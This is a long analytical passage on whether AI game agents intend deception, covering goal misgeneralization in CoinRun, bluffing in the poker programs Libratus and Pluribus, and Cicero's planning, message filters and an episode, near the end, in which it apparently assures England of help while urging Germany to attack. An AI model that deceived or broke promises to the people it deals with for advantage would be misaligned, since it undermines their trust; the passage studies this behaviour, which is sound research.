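An agent that runs to the right still picks up many coins by accident. In a later experiment, described in a paper also called *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first figure is weak evidence that the agent wanted coins and often failed to get them. The small difference may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same as when it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that seeing the coin had a slight effect, since their agent missed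 it a little less often than one that treated it as invisible.

Changing the training levels made much more difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became far less likely to run past it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it went for coins wherever they were. The reward function was the same throughout. What an agent learns to pursue therefore also depends on the situations it trains in, so a causal model in which the policy depends only on the reward function would omit an important cause.

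It is hard to say exactly what the original agent was pursuing. Its critic, the component that predicts future reward, gave its highest ratings at the end wall, and a coin in view made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor, which chooses the moves, went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to head right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

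Even an agent that can observe its rewards may not pursue them. Shah and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though its observations included its past rewards.

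### Did the agent intend to get the coin?

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test for intent to the CoinRun agents. They say that when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of the original agent, it still went to the end of the level. They conclude that it did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its route. The agent trained with coins in varied places does change its route, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin.

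The conclusions are plausible, but the experiment is not quite the one their definition calls for. Langosco and colleagues' main experiment put coins in random places, which changes the route to the coin without guaranteeing that the agent gets it. To guarantee the coin, they would have had to award it wherever the agent went, and then see whether the agent still went anywhere. Even putting the coin directly in front of the agent would be a poor substitute, because reaching the coin normally ends the level before the agent can show whether it would have carried on.

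Moving the coin is still a useful test of whether the agent adapts when different actions lead to the coin. The second agent passes this test with a frozen policy, because it can see where the coin is and has learned to go there. So a frozen policy can pursue something, at least in this limited sense, if it can observe the relevant changes. The agent might consistently try to get coins even if it fails to respond to a change in the scoring rules.

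### When a means becomes the goal

Of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the one most relevant to deception involved keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did best by collecting every key. The experimenters then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying.

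Deceiving an opponent is a means of winning, as collecting keys is a means of opening chests. A program trained to win might therefore learn to try to cause its opponents' mistakes, whether or not those mistakes help it win.

The feint game shows how we might detect this. The attacker strikes in the south, and he does better if the defender has gone north. A program that pursues victory and a program that pursues getting defenders into the north will both feint, so we can't distinguish them by watching them play. Now suppose the attack will be in the north, and the program can see this order before it moves. The attacker wins with probability 0.3 if the defender is in the north and 0.9 if the defender is in the south. The defenders respond to feints as they did before, and a feint still reduces the payoff by 0.1. Feinting towards the north is now worth

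0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.32

and holding back is worth

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60

A program whose goal is to win will not feint if it understands the order. A program will feint anyway if its goal is to draw defenders into the north, but also if it has only acquired a habit of feinting or doesn't understand an order it never saw in training.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell goals from habits. They ask how probable a sequence of moves τ would be if the program were pursuing some reward function R. Since they don't know which one, they take a weighted average over the possibilities:

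p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

They compare p_agent(τ) with p_device(τ), a similar average over fixed rules of behaviour that need not serve any goal. If p_agent(τ) is higher, they count the program as goal-directed.

An experiment in a small grid world tested whether a policy's behaviour was better explained by a goal or by a fixed rule. It compared the policy's negative log probability under each assumption, where a lower number means a better fit. One policy walked to where the goal used to be after the goal had moved. It scored 14.1 on the assumption that it had a goal and 30 on the assumption that it was following a fixed rule. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. It scored 72 for a goal and 69 for a fixed rule, so the fixed rule was the slightly better explanation.

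Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and that systems with several agents don't fit naturally into the method. Both problems affect poker and Diplomacy. The method also measures only whether the program acts as if it had a goal. Shah and colleagues say that their definition of a goal doesn't require the program to represent the goal internally or want to achieve it.

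### The case for saying that the program wants to win

Always going right kept working for the CoinRun agent because no opponent was trying to exploit it. In self-play, a poker program that tried to make its opponents fold, however many chips it risked, would soon meet opponents that had learned to call, and it would lose chips. Training against opponents that adapt should therefore eliminate many substitutes for the goal of winning, much as scattering the coins eliminated "go right", but not those that coincide with winning in every situation the program meets. Still, a program that plays well against many new opponents is more likely to be trying to win than the CoinRun agent was to be trying to get coins.

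In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues more generally that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He also thinks that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

Run-time search strengthens the case that winning is the agent's own goal when the program chooses each move by its estimated chance of victory. That estimate can be wrong, as the CoinRun critic's was, so the program may be pursuing positions that merely resembled winning ones in training. But when the search reaches the end of the game, the rules determine who has won, so the program doesn't need a learned estimate.

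A different argument starts from why training produced the behaviour. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is why natural selection preserved hearts. Similarly, training preserved bluffs because they won chips, so we can say their purpose is to win chips. On this view, a program's bluffs have that purpose even when it is no longer learning, and even when they fail because an opponent calls every bet, just as a failing heart's function is still to pump blood.

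The function of a program's behaviour isn't enough to give the program a goal, because behaviour can have one function while the agent pursues something different. In CoinRun, training preserved the agent's habit of going right because it led to the coin, the only thing that earned a reward. By that reasoning, the function of going right is to get the coin, yet the agent runs past the coin when it is placed somewhere else.

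The function of a bluff therefore explains why the program has it, and is enough for the bluff to count as functional deception. To say that the program bluffs in order to win, we also need evidence that it would do something else if it could tell that bluffing no longer helped.

### Does it matter who chose the goal?

A soldier who plans a false attack has intentions of his own, even though he did not choose his objective. A critic who shares Harin Sellahewa's doubts could say that a program has only its programmers' goals.

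Human desires have outside causes too. Evolution gave us hunger, and many people support a football team because their parents did. A hungry person walking to a shop still intends to buy food. The same is true when someone instils the desire deliberately. A father might bring up his daughter to get money from strangers by telling them made-up sad stories, and reward her whenever it worked. He would be largely to blame, but she would still intend to deceive the strangers. So the fact that designers chose what to reward doesn't show that the program has no goal of its own.

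The comparison can't show that the program has a goal of its own, though, because we already know that the daughter wants things. If a stranger gave her the money before she began her story, she might well not tell it, and if a story stopped working, she would try another. We have to find out whether anything similar is true of a program.

Unlike a frozen poker program, she can also come to reject what her father taught her, because she cares about other things and keeps learning from experience. A man with severe amnesia who can no longer learn anything new can still put the kettle on intending to make tea, so being unable to learn doesn't by itself show that the program's goal isn't its own. The program's lack of other goals is a bigger difference. When someone gives up an evening with friends to practise poker, we learn something about how much winning matters to him. A program that can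 only play poker never has to give anything up, so we have less evidence to distinguish wanting to win from merely being good at poker.

### The program, its training or its designers

When a poker program bluffs and its opponent folds, the program, its training process or its designers might have intended the deception. The training process, which Kenton and colleagues treat as an agent, shaped the program to bluff. But training ended before this game began, so the process could at most have intended bluffs in general, not this one. The designers are people, so they can certainly have intentions, unlike the other two, for which this is in doubt. But whether they intended the bluffs is still an open question.

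In comments for the Science Media Centre, Daniel Chávez Heras objects that Park and colleagues' survey overlooks whoever gives AI systems their goals. He thinks moral agency is distributed among the system and the people and organisations that make and use it. He asks who is more deceptive, a system trained to excel at Diplomacy, poker or StarCraft, or the company that tried to persuade us that it wouldn't lie to win.

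This is a good reason not to let companies blame their programs. But the company misleads the public about what its program will do, while the program misleads an opponent about its cards or plans. A company could mislead the public without having any particular bluff in mind. Treating everyone as part of one system also doesn't tell us what each part intended. A bank may be responsible for everything its staff tell customers, but we can still ask whether a particular cashier lied.

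*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* gives a more definite answer by assessing intent at the level of design. This works well for one of its case studies, an agent for games in which players hide their roles. The developers built the agent to predict how each possible action would change the other players' beliefs about its role, so that it could deceive those players.

The approach works less well for deception that nobody planned. The paper adopts a definition of deception that requires intent, and it accepts that Cicero's designers did not aim for it to deceive. If intent lies in the design, Cicero should not count as deceptive. The paper classifies it as deceptive anyway because of what it caused other players to accept, which in effect drops the requirement of intent.

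The paper also says that developers who don't know their algorithm deceives people are still responsible for the deception. That seems right, but someone can be responsible for a result without intending it, as a builder may be when a building collapses.

Ward and colleagues' definition can show when designers intend the deception as well as the winning. Suppose a team is training a poker program and could add a rule against betting on weak hands. The team expects the program to win 5 chips per hundred hands without the rule and 2 with it. Because the team cares only about winnings, it leaves the rule out. If the program were certain to win 5 chips per hundred hands even with the rule, adding it would be just as good, so the team intends the winnings.

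Whether the team intends the bluffs depends on what it believes. If it knows that the extra 3 chips come from bluffing, it intends the bluffs too. This is because adding the rule would be just as good if the program were certain to make the same bluffs anyway, since it would still win 5 chips. But if the team has never thought about bluffing, and believes that betting on weak hands pays off because those hands sometimes improve, then bluffing isn't part of its model of the game. The team intends to produce a program that wins, but it doesn't intend the program to deceive anyone, much as Louis did not intend to run over his uncle.

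The designers of a program for a negotiation game might even reward winning because they expect honest players to do better, and then find that the program lies. The lies would defeat part of the designers' plan, even if they helped the program win. Meta's researchers may have been in a similar position, since they wanted Cicero's dialogue to be largely honest.

Suppose two teams produce identical poker programs, but only one team expected bluffing. The programs make the same bets against the same opponents and respond in the same way to any change in the game. If we assess intent at the level of design, only one program's bluffs are intentional. That may be the right way to judge the teams, but if either program has its own reasons for bluffing, so does the other. To find out whether they have such reasons, we have to look at how the programs choose their bets.

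## Do poker programs intend their bluffs?

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built two programs that beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards and shares up to five more with the whole table. Over four rounds of betting, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Libratus won its match in 2017 at the two-player game, known as heads-up. Pluribus followed in 2019 and plays at a table of six. Brown and Sandholm explain in their papers how each program chooses its bets, so we can ask what a bluff was for without having to guess from the play alone.

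### How the programs learned to bluff

Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action in poker depends on how likely the player is to take it. They call bluffing "a necessary feature" of any competitive strategy, but add that always bluffing would be a bad strategy. So they expected their programs to bluff, though they didn't write the bluffs themselves. Libratus used no human data, and Pluribus began by playing at random against copies of itself.

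Both programs learned through counterfactual regret minimisation. The algorithm simulates a hand, goes back to each decision one player made, and calculates how much better or worse every other available action would have done. It can do this because it has access to every simulated player's strategy. It adds each action's difference to a running total, called the action's regret, and then makes actions with high totals more likely.

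A very simple poker game illustrates this, though neither Brown and Sandholm nor Ward and colleagues work through this example. Two players each put 1 chip into the pot. One of them, the bettor, is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and only he knows which. He can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or he can bet 2 more chips. If he bets, his opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 2 chips as well.

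Suppose both players start by choosing at random. With a losing hand, a bet wins 1 chip if the opponent folds and loses 3 if the opponent calls. That averages −1, the same as checking, so the player has no regret either way. With a winning hand, betting wins 2 on average and checking only 1, so the regret for betting goes up. The opponent's regret for calling also goes up, because half the bets are bluffs, so calling breaks even on average while folding always loses 1 chip.

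The opponent therefore starts to call more, and the bettor bluffs less. The two strategies may keep swinging, but their averages settle at a point where the bettor bets all his winning hands and bluffs with half his losing ones, and the opponent calls half the bets. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and it is worth 0.5 chips a hand to the bettor.

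Regret compares what an action earned with what the alternatives would have earned, and tests for intent start with the same comparison. But the algorithm never calculates how well an alternative would have done if some outcome had been guaranteed. Regret can therefore explain why the bluffs survived training, but not which of their effects made them worthwhile.

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for the algorithm to consider separately. Brown and Sandholm therefore group similar hands and bet sizes and compute a rough strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint. They report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the blueprint for Pluribus took eight days to compute on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

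In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, regret minimisation leads to an equilibrium, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average if the players take turns in each position. Neither guarantee holds with six players. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to build a program that would consistently beat good players, whether or not its strategy was an equilibrium.

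The poker professional Darren Elias said an early version of Pluribus bluffed too often, according to an article on the website Portside. The researchers took suggestions from him and other players, modified the program and retrained it. By the standard applied to the imaginary design team, Brown and Sandholm very probably intended their programs to bluff, since they knew winning required it.

### Choosing a bet during play

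Some poker programs do no reasoning while they play. According to Newall (2018), in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, a computer solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes in 2015, after 68 days of calculation. A program that plays this solution looks up each action in a stored table, and some of those actions are bluffs. Its policy does not change during play, so it would bet the same way even if it were given a guarantee about the opponent.

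Libratus and Pluribus rely on their blueprints only early in a hand. Libratus normally starts searching in the third round of betting, and Pluribus in the second, or in the first if an opponent makes an unusual bet. So the same program can produce bluffs in different ways. When Pluribus raises on a poor hand in the first round, it is usually following a stored rule, but it computes its later bluffs by searching during play.

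Searching in poker is harder than in chess because opponents can respond to a strategy as a whole. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes its opponent will always choose each option a third of the time, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But a real opponent could switch to always playing paper, and the program would lose every time.

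To avoid this mistake, Pluribus lets the players in its search change strategy. Where the search stops looking ahead, each player can choose one of four ways to play the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided strategy does badly in this search because the simulated opponents can choose the response that exploits it.

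Pluribus also calculates a balanced strategy for all the hands it could be holding before it looks up the action for the hand it has. If it bet only with the best possible hand, its opponents would know to fold.

Pluribus computes a strategy in which it bets some of the time with certain weak hands, then applies that strategy to the hand it holds. This differs from a player looking at his weak cards and wondering how to make his opponent fold. A human player could do something similar to Pluribus by deciding in advance to bluff whenever the second hand of his watch was in the top half of the dial. He would have a reason for his strategy, but no special reason to bluff on this hand rather than the last one.

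### The matches and a bluff

Researchers measure poker winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any action. Libratus beat four heads-up specialists by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

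Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won by 48 units with a standard error of 25. In another 10,000 hands, five copies of Pluribus played against a single professional, either Elias or Chris Ferguson, and won by an average of 32 units with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI says that if each chip were worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand against five humans, and that professionals consider this a decisive margin. The statistical evidence is much weaker than for Libratus, although the results were significant after Brown and Sandholm used a technique to reduce the effect of luck. We can't tell from a win rate how much of the winnings came from bluffing.

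As an example of a bluff, Park and colleagues cite a video in which Pluribus makes a large bet without the best cards and the other players fold. Carnegie Mellon University captions its video "a massive bluff against pro players". The example is sound, but the preprint of the survey wrongly describes Pluribus as the first AI system to achieve superhuman performance in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Heads-up poker has two players, and Libratus had already beaten professionals at it. Park and colleagues themselves say that Pluribus played five professionals in the video.

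The error doesn't affect whether Pluribus bluffed, but it does affect the explanation of why. In the two-player game, Libratus could aim for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, whatever the opponent thinks or does. Pluribus had no such guarantee at a table of six, so a guarantee can't explain why its bluffs worked.

Hernandez (2019), in *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*, describes one of Pluribus's bluffs. Pluribus had the ace and two of clubs and raised to $250. Two players called, which made the pot $800. The first three shared cards were the jack of spades, five of diamonds and king of clubs, and Pluribus bet $800 without even a pair. One player folded, but Linus Loeliger called. After the next card, a three of hearts, Pluribus bet $2,400 and Loeliger called again. After the last card, an eight of spades, Pluribus bet its remaining $6,550, and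 Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won.

The last bet is the best test of intent. Earlier in the hand, a four would have given Pluribus a straight, so its bets could win in more than one way. After the last card, it had almost no chance of winning except by making Loeliger fold. The pot held $7,200, so if checking was sure to lose, the bet was worth making as long as Loeliger folded at least 48% of the time.

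### Is it deception or arithmetic?

Brown told Hernandez that bluffing is "really about math", although people think of it as a very human ability that involves looking into the other person's eyes. Elias drew a similar conclusion from playing against Pluribus, calling poker "pure numbers and percentages". Sandholm was more willing to talk about deception, at least by an opponent. He told Hernandez that in poker "you have to think about whether your adversary is trying to deceive you".

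Brown is right that a player can bluff well without reading faces, but such a bluff can still be deceptive. A professional who bluffs entirely by calculating from memorised odds still means to mislead his opponent. Michael Gagliano, who also lost to Pluribus, said the experience made him think more about the mathematics of each situation. If he now calculates his bluffs more carefully, he still intends them. Whether a calculated bluff is intended depends on whether the opponent's response is, in the calculation, a reason for the bet.

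Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* gives two different explanations of why Pluribus bluffs. Its reporter writes that Pluribus sees bluffing as a strategy to get its opponent to fold even when Pluribus has a weak hand, and not as a lie. Brown, in the same article, says the program "knows that if it only bets if it has a good hand", its opponent will know to fold. On his explanation, Pluribus bluffs so that opponents will keep calling when its hand is good.

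Neither remark is evidence of what the program knows or sees. "Knows" may just be a convenient way to describe an algorithm that gives low scores to unbalanced strategies. But both purposes make sense for a poker player, and the simple game shows when each applies.

### Testing the bluff

In the simple game, the bettor always does best to bet his winning hands, so his only decision is how often to bluff with his losing hands. His average winnings per hand depend on how often he bluffs and how often the opponent calls.

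| Opponent calls | Never bluffs | Bluffs half the time | Always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bets | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A quarter of bets | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Half of bets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All bets | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The balanced strategy of bluffing half the time earns 0.5 against every opponent. Equilibrium play is attractive because the bettor doesn't need to know anything about his opponent.

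Suppose first that the opponent calls half the bets and will never change. Never bluffing earns 0.5 against this opponent, which is already as good as the bettor's own strategy, so we don't have to guarantee any outcomes to make it as good. Under the definition from Ward and colleagues, the bettor therefore intends nothing by his bluffs compared with never bluffing, not even the folds that win him pots.

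The prospect of a fold gave the bluffer no reason to prefer bluffing to checking, because the two choices were worth the same on average. This can be hard to accept because, once he has bet, he certainly wants a fold, which gains him 1 chip, while a call loses him 3. But wanting a fold at that point is different from having bet in order to get one.

Now suppose the opponent adapts to the bettor's strategy. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent learns that every bet means a winning hand and stops calling. The bettor then wins 1 chip with his good hands and loses 1 with his bad ones, for an average of 0. Always bluffing also earns 0, because the opponent learns to call every time. The balanced strategy still earns 0.5, so the bettor now has a good reason to bluff.

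To find that reason, we ask what would have to be certain for never bluffing to earn 0.5 as well. Under the balanced strategy, the bettor has a winning hand and the opponent calls in a quarter of all deals, and each of these calls earns the bettor 2 chips more than a fold would. If these calls were certain to continue even if he never bluffed, never bluffing would earn an extra 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and match the balanced strategy. So by bluffing, the bettor intends to keep the opponent calling his strong bets, which is the purpose Brown described.

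The folds contribute less. A bluff wins the pot in one deal out of eight, and each time the bettor is 2 chips better off than if he had checked and lost. If the opponent were certain to give up the pot in those deals even after a check, never bluffing would earn 0.25, which is not enough by itself. Guaranteeing half the calls as well brings the total to 0.5. The folds therefore belong to a minimal set too, so by the definition the bettor intends them as part of his reason for bluffing.

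With an opponent who is too cautious, the fold becomes the main point. If he calls only a quarter of bets and never changes, a bluff with a losing hand is worth

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

and a check is worth −1. A bettor who knows this will bluff with every losing hand. If the opponent were sure to give up the pot just as often after a check, checking would be worth

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5

and there would be no need to bluff. The bettor intends the fold, which is the purpose that the reporter described.

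The choice of reference policy can also reverse the verdict. Suppose a player uses the balanced strategy against the cautious opponent and earns 0.5. He intends the folds if the reference policy is never bluffing, which earns 0.25, but he intends nothing if it is always bluffing, which earns 0.75 and so is already better without any guarantee. Never bluffing seems the right reference when we want to know why he bluffs at all. Using always bluffing as the reference would help explain why he doesn't bluff more, which would be because he has made a mistake or doesn't know how cautious his opponent is.

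### Which model fits Pluribus?

Ward and colleagues' main definition concerns the agent's own model of the world, so we can't freely choose whether to treat the opponent as fixed or adapting. When Pluribus searches for a good strategy, its simulated opponents adjust to whatever it tries. In Hammond and colleagues' mechanism-variable models, the arrows between the players' rules would form a cycle, because each player's best rule depends on the other's.

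This favours Brown's explanation. In the searched part of a hand, Pluribus bluffs mainly as part of a strategy that stops its opponents from folding whenever it is strong, and the folds it wins are at most part of the reason. Any intention therefore belongs to the strategy for all its hands, not to the single bet against Loeliger. The strategy benefited from betting some hands like the ace and two of clubs, but by Pluribus's own calculations, checking that particular hand may have been worth at least as much as betting it.

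Pluribus's play against weak opponents supports the view that it doesn't bluff with the aim of making them fold. A player with that aim would bluff more against a cautious opponent and less against a stubborn one. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that doesn't adapt to its opponents' tendencies, so it would win fewer chips from a cautious player than it could. Brown and Sandholm chose this design because a player who departs from a balanced strategy to exploit an opponent's weakness creates a weakness of his own.

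Libratus changed a little more. Each night, it computed better responses to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most. But the aim was mainly to repair gaps in its own strategy, and Brown and Sandholm say that, to a first approximation, it didn't exploit its opponents' mistakes.

We could check the explanation by changing the opponents in the program's search. If they always called half of all bets, whatever the program did, bluffing and not bluffing would be equally good, so the program might still bluff. We could break the tie by making the opponents call 60% of bets. In the simple game, never bluffing would then earn 0.6 and the balanced strategy 0.5, so a program that searches well should stop bluffing. The blueprint would keep bluffing in the first round until it was retrained.

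A program that passed this test would bluff because of how its opponents respond, and would adjust without retraining when that reason disappeared. This is considerably more than we can say for the firefly. It is still less than we expect of a person, because we would have to rewrite the program's model of the game ourselves. Pluribus, for example, would not detect that five real players had agreed before a match to call 60% of bets.

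### Does Pluribus represent what its opponents believe?

Under the traditional definition of deception, it matters whether Pluribus aims to influence its opponents' beliefs as well as their calls and folds. The best candidate for a representation of those beliefs is a set of probabilities. Throughout a hand, Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each set of cards it could hold, ignoring the cards it actually holds.

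In the simple game, the balanced bettor bets with all his winning hands and half his losing ones, so two-thirds of his bets come from winning hands. When he bets, an opponent who knows this strategy will raise the estimated probability that he has a winning hand from 1/2 to 2/3. A program that holds a losing hand but calculates a 2/3 probability that its hand is a winner has calculated what such an opponent should believe. Brown and Sandholm use the word "belief" when they describe DeepStack, a rival poker program that estimates the value of a position from the probabilities both players should assign to each other's hands.

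The search also depends on these probabilities in the right way. The simulated opponents can't see the program's cards, so they must treat a bluff and a strong bet alike. If we changed the search so that they could see the cards, they would call every bluff. In the simple game, a bluff would then lose 3 chips and a check only 1, so the program would stop bluffing. Its bluffs therefore depend on its opponents not knowing its cards, and the search represents this lack of knowledge.

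But the probabilities come entirely from the program's own strategy. They are what an ideal opponent would believe if he knew how Pluribus plays, which Loeliger didn't. Suppose a friend had seen Pluribus's cards and whispered to Loeliger that it had nothing. Loeliger's belief would have changed completely, while the probabilities in the program would have stayed the same. A human bluffer who noticed the whisper would probably have given up the bluff.

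*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* divides deception into "model-free" and "model-based" kinds, and Pluribus's bluffs are hard to class as either. Pluribus learned by trial and error, but its search represents and takes account of the beliefs a perfect reasoner would form from each bet, though such an opponent may not exist.

A further difficulty is that the perfect reasoner isn't mistaken about anything. He thinks the chance that the bettor has a winning hand is 2/3, and over many bets he is right. He folds half the time because he loses 1 chip on average whether he calls or folds. The bluff works by raising his estimate of the chance that the bettor has a strong hand, without giving him an outright false belief. Fallis and Lewis would still call this deception, since the bet misleads him about this particular hand and the bettor benefits. Under Mahon's traditional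 definition, it is doubtful that he has been deceived.

Sahbane and colleagues' behavioural definition of belief gives a clearer answer. An opponent who folds to a bluff acts as he would if he had seen that the bettor held a winning hand, and he would have called if he had seen a losing one. By that definition, he falsely believes the bettor's hand is a winner. If the bettor intended the fold, he has deceived the opponent. Whether he intended it depends on how the opponent plays. A bettor who exploits a cautious opponent easily meets the test for intent, while one who plays the balanced strategy against an opponent who adapts meets it only because the folds were part of his reason for betting.

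Professional players know that Pluribus bluffs and try to estimate how often, but they aren't perfect reasoners, and some will sometimes be convinced that it has a strong hand when it doesn't. Pluribus profits from these mistakes but can't detect them. It would have computed its last bet the same way against anyone who had made the same calls as Loeliger, whatever that player believed about its cards.

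## Did Diplomacy-playing agents intend to break their promises?

Pluribus had no way to find out what Loeliger believed about its cards. Cicero had more evidence of what the other players believed, because it exchanged messages with them. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins outright. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. A player can rarely advance without support from another player's armies or fleets, so everyone has to make agreements, but the rules don't enforce them.

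Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, entered Cicero in 40 online games against 82 people, who didn't know that one of the players was a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, while Park and colleagues accuse it of planning its deceptions in advance. Cicero's design settles part of this disagreement.

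### From plans to messages

Cicero has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. Before each message, the planner gives the language model a set of moves for Cicero and the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues call this set an "intent", but it is only a list of orders, so "plan" is a safer word when asking whether Cicero intended anything.

The planner first predicts what the other players will do. It assumes that people partly pursue their own advantage and partly do what people usually do in such a position after such a conversation. For each player, it looks for the policy π that maximises

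expected score of π − λ × (distance of π from τ)

where τ is a prediction learned from human games, which takes the conversation into account. A large λ means that the planner expects the player to follow habit, and a small one that it expects self-interest. Cicero then chooses its own moves *a* to maximise

expected score of *a* + 0.003 × log τ(*a*)

The second term favours moves that fit what Cicero has said, but only slightly. Suppose that after a conversation, a human player would be ten times as likely to keep an agreement as to break it. Leaving aside some adjustments for particular situations, Cicero will still break the agreement if doing so raises its expected score by more than about 0.007 (0.003 × log 10). That is about a twentieth of an average player's expected score, which is 1/7.

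The estimates of expected score come from self-play in which the agents exchanged no messages. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they didn't try to include conversation in this training. So training never rewarded Cicero for anything it said, whereas a poker program's training did reward its bluffs.

Cicero also chooses a move to propose to the other player. It considers moves that this player might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly suggest, and picks the one with the highest expected score for itself. Its language model then writes a message that fits both players' moves. The model learned to write from almost 13 million messages between human players, and during play it imitates players rated in roughly the top fifth.

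To teach the language model how messages relate to plans, the researchers needed a plan for every human message. The moves people later made were a poor guide, because people lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict what an honest speaker would do, leaving out of its training data the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. The language model was still trained on lies, but each lie was usually paired with the plan it described. If someone wrote that he would leave Belgium alone and then attacked it, the plan paired with his message would probably not include the attack. The language model therefore learned to write messages that match the plan it receives. Park and colleagues say that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset, which suggests that the language model saw only honest messages, but only the model that supplied the plans was trained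 on that subset.

Filters then reject some of the messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense. Another filter rejects a message if it would make Cicero's planned moves look less likely to someone reading the conversation. For each of eight candidate messages, a value filter predicts how the recipient would respond and estimates how well Cicero's planned moves would then do. If the estimates differ enough, it discards the worst three messages and picks one of the others at random. The researchers set the threshold so this would happen about 15% of the time.

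Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest version at the end of the turn. At several points in a turn, the aim of winning can therefore affect what Cicero says or whether its earlier statements stay true.

| Step | What decides the result | Influence of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Cicero's moves | Expected score, with a small bonus for fitting the conversation | Direct |
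| Choosing what to propose | Expected score for Cicero, among plausible moves | Direct |
| Filling in moves for later turns | Imitation of human players | None, beyond the current plan |
| Writing the message | Imitation of highly rated players | Only through whom it imitates |
| Checking for nonsense and for a match with the plan | Predictions about language and moves | None, beyond the current plan |
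| Applying the value filter | Expected score after the recipient's response | Direct, when the filter acts |
| Recalculating the plan | Expected score, as before | Direct, and can make an earlier message false |

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position that shows how quickly plans can change. Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will retreat, withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England accepts but also asks Cicero to leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are. So, unlike Pluribus, Cicero responds to evidence of what a particular opponent is thinking.

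### What the designers claimed

Mike Lewis claimed that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally, and the Cicero team said much the same in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Posting as MetaAI_Official, they wrote that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed with a player, because it may change its mind, but that it doesn't intentionally lie to mislead people. They added that the best human players rarely lie either, because lying destroys trust. Meta AI presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player.

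Lewis's reason is that Cicero's messages matched its plans at the time, which is mostly true. Expert players judged unfiltered messages that the language model wrote for 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the plan. Cicero also had a filter to remove messages that didn't match its plans. In a test, the filter caught 13 of 20 such messages. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero still occasionally contradicted its plans in games.

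A message that matches the plan can also be deceptive. The plan covers only the moves of Cicero and the player it is writing to, so if Cicero has urged Germany to attack England, the plan for a message to England leaves out the German attack. Bakhtin and colleagues considered including other players' moves, but thought that richer plans would be harder to choose and to match with human messages.

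The designers also didn't want Cicero to be completely open. They introduced the value filter partly because Cicero sometimes revealed an attack to its victim. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where players shouldn't announce that they are about to play rock. Keeping quiet about an attack can help to maintain a false belief without being a lie. A friendly message that leaves out the attack may deceive someone as effectively as packing a bag to make them think you are leaving, which is Kant's example.

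### The promise to England

The exchange that Park and colleagues call premeditated took place in game 438141, where Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea, then told England it would help if anyone invaded there. It then told Germany to go ahead, adding that England thought it had Cicero's support. Cicero finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

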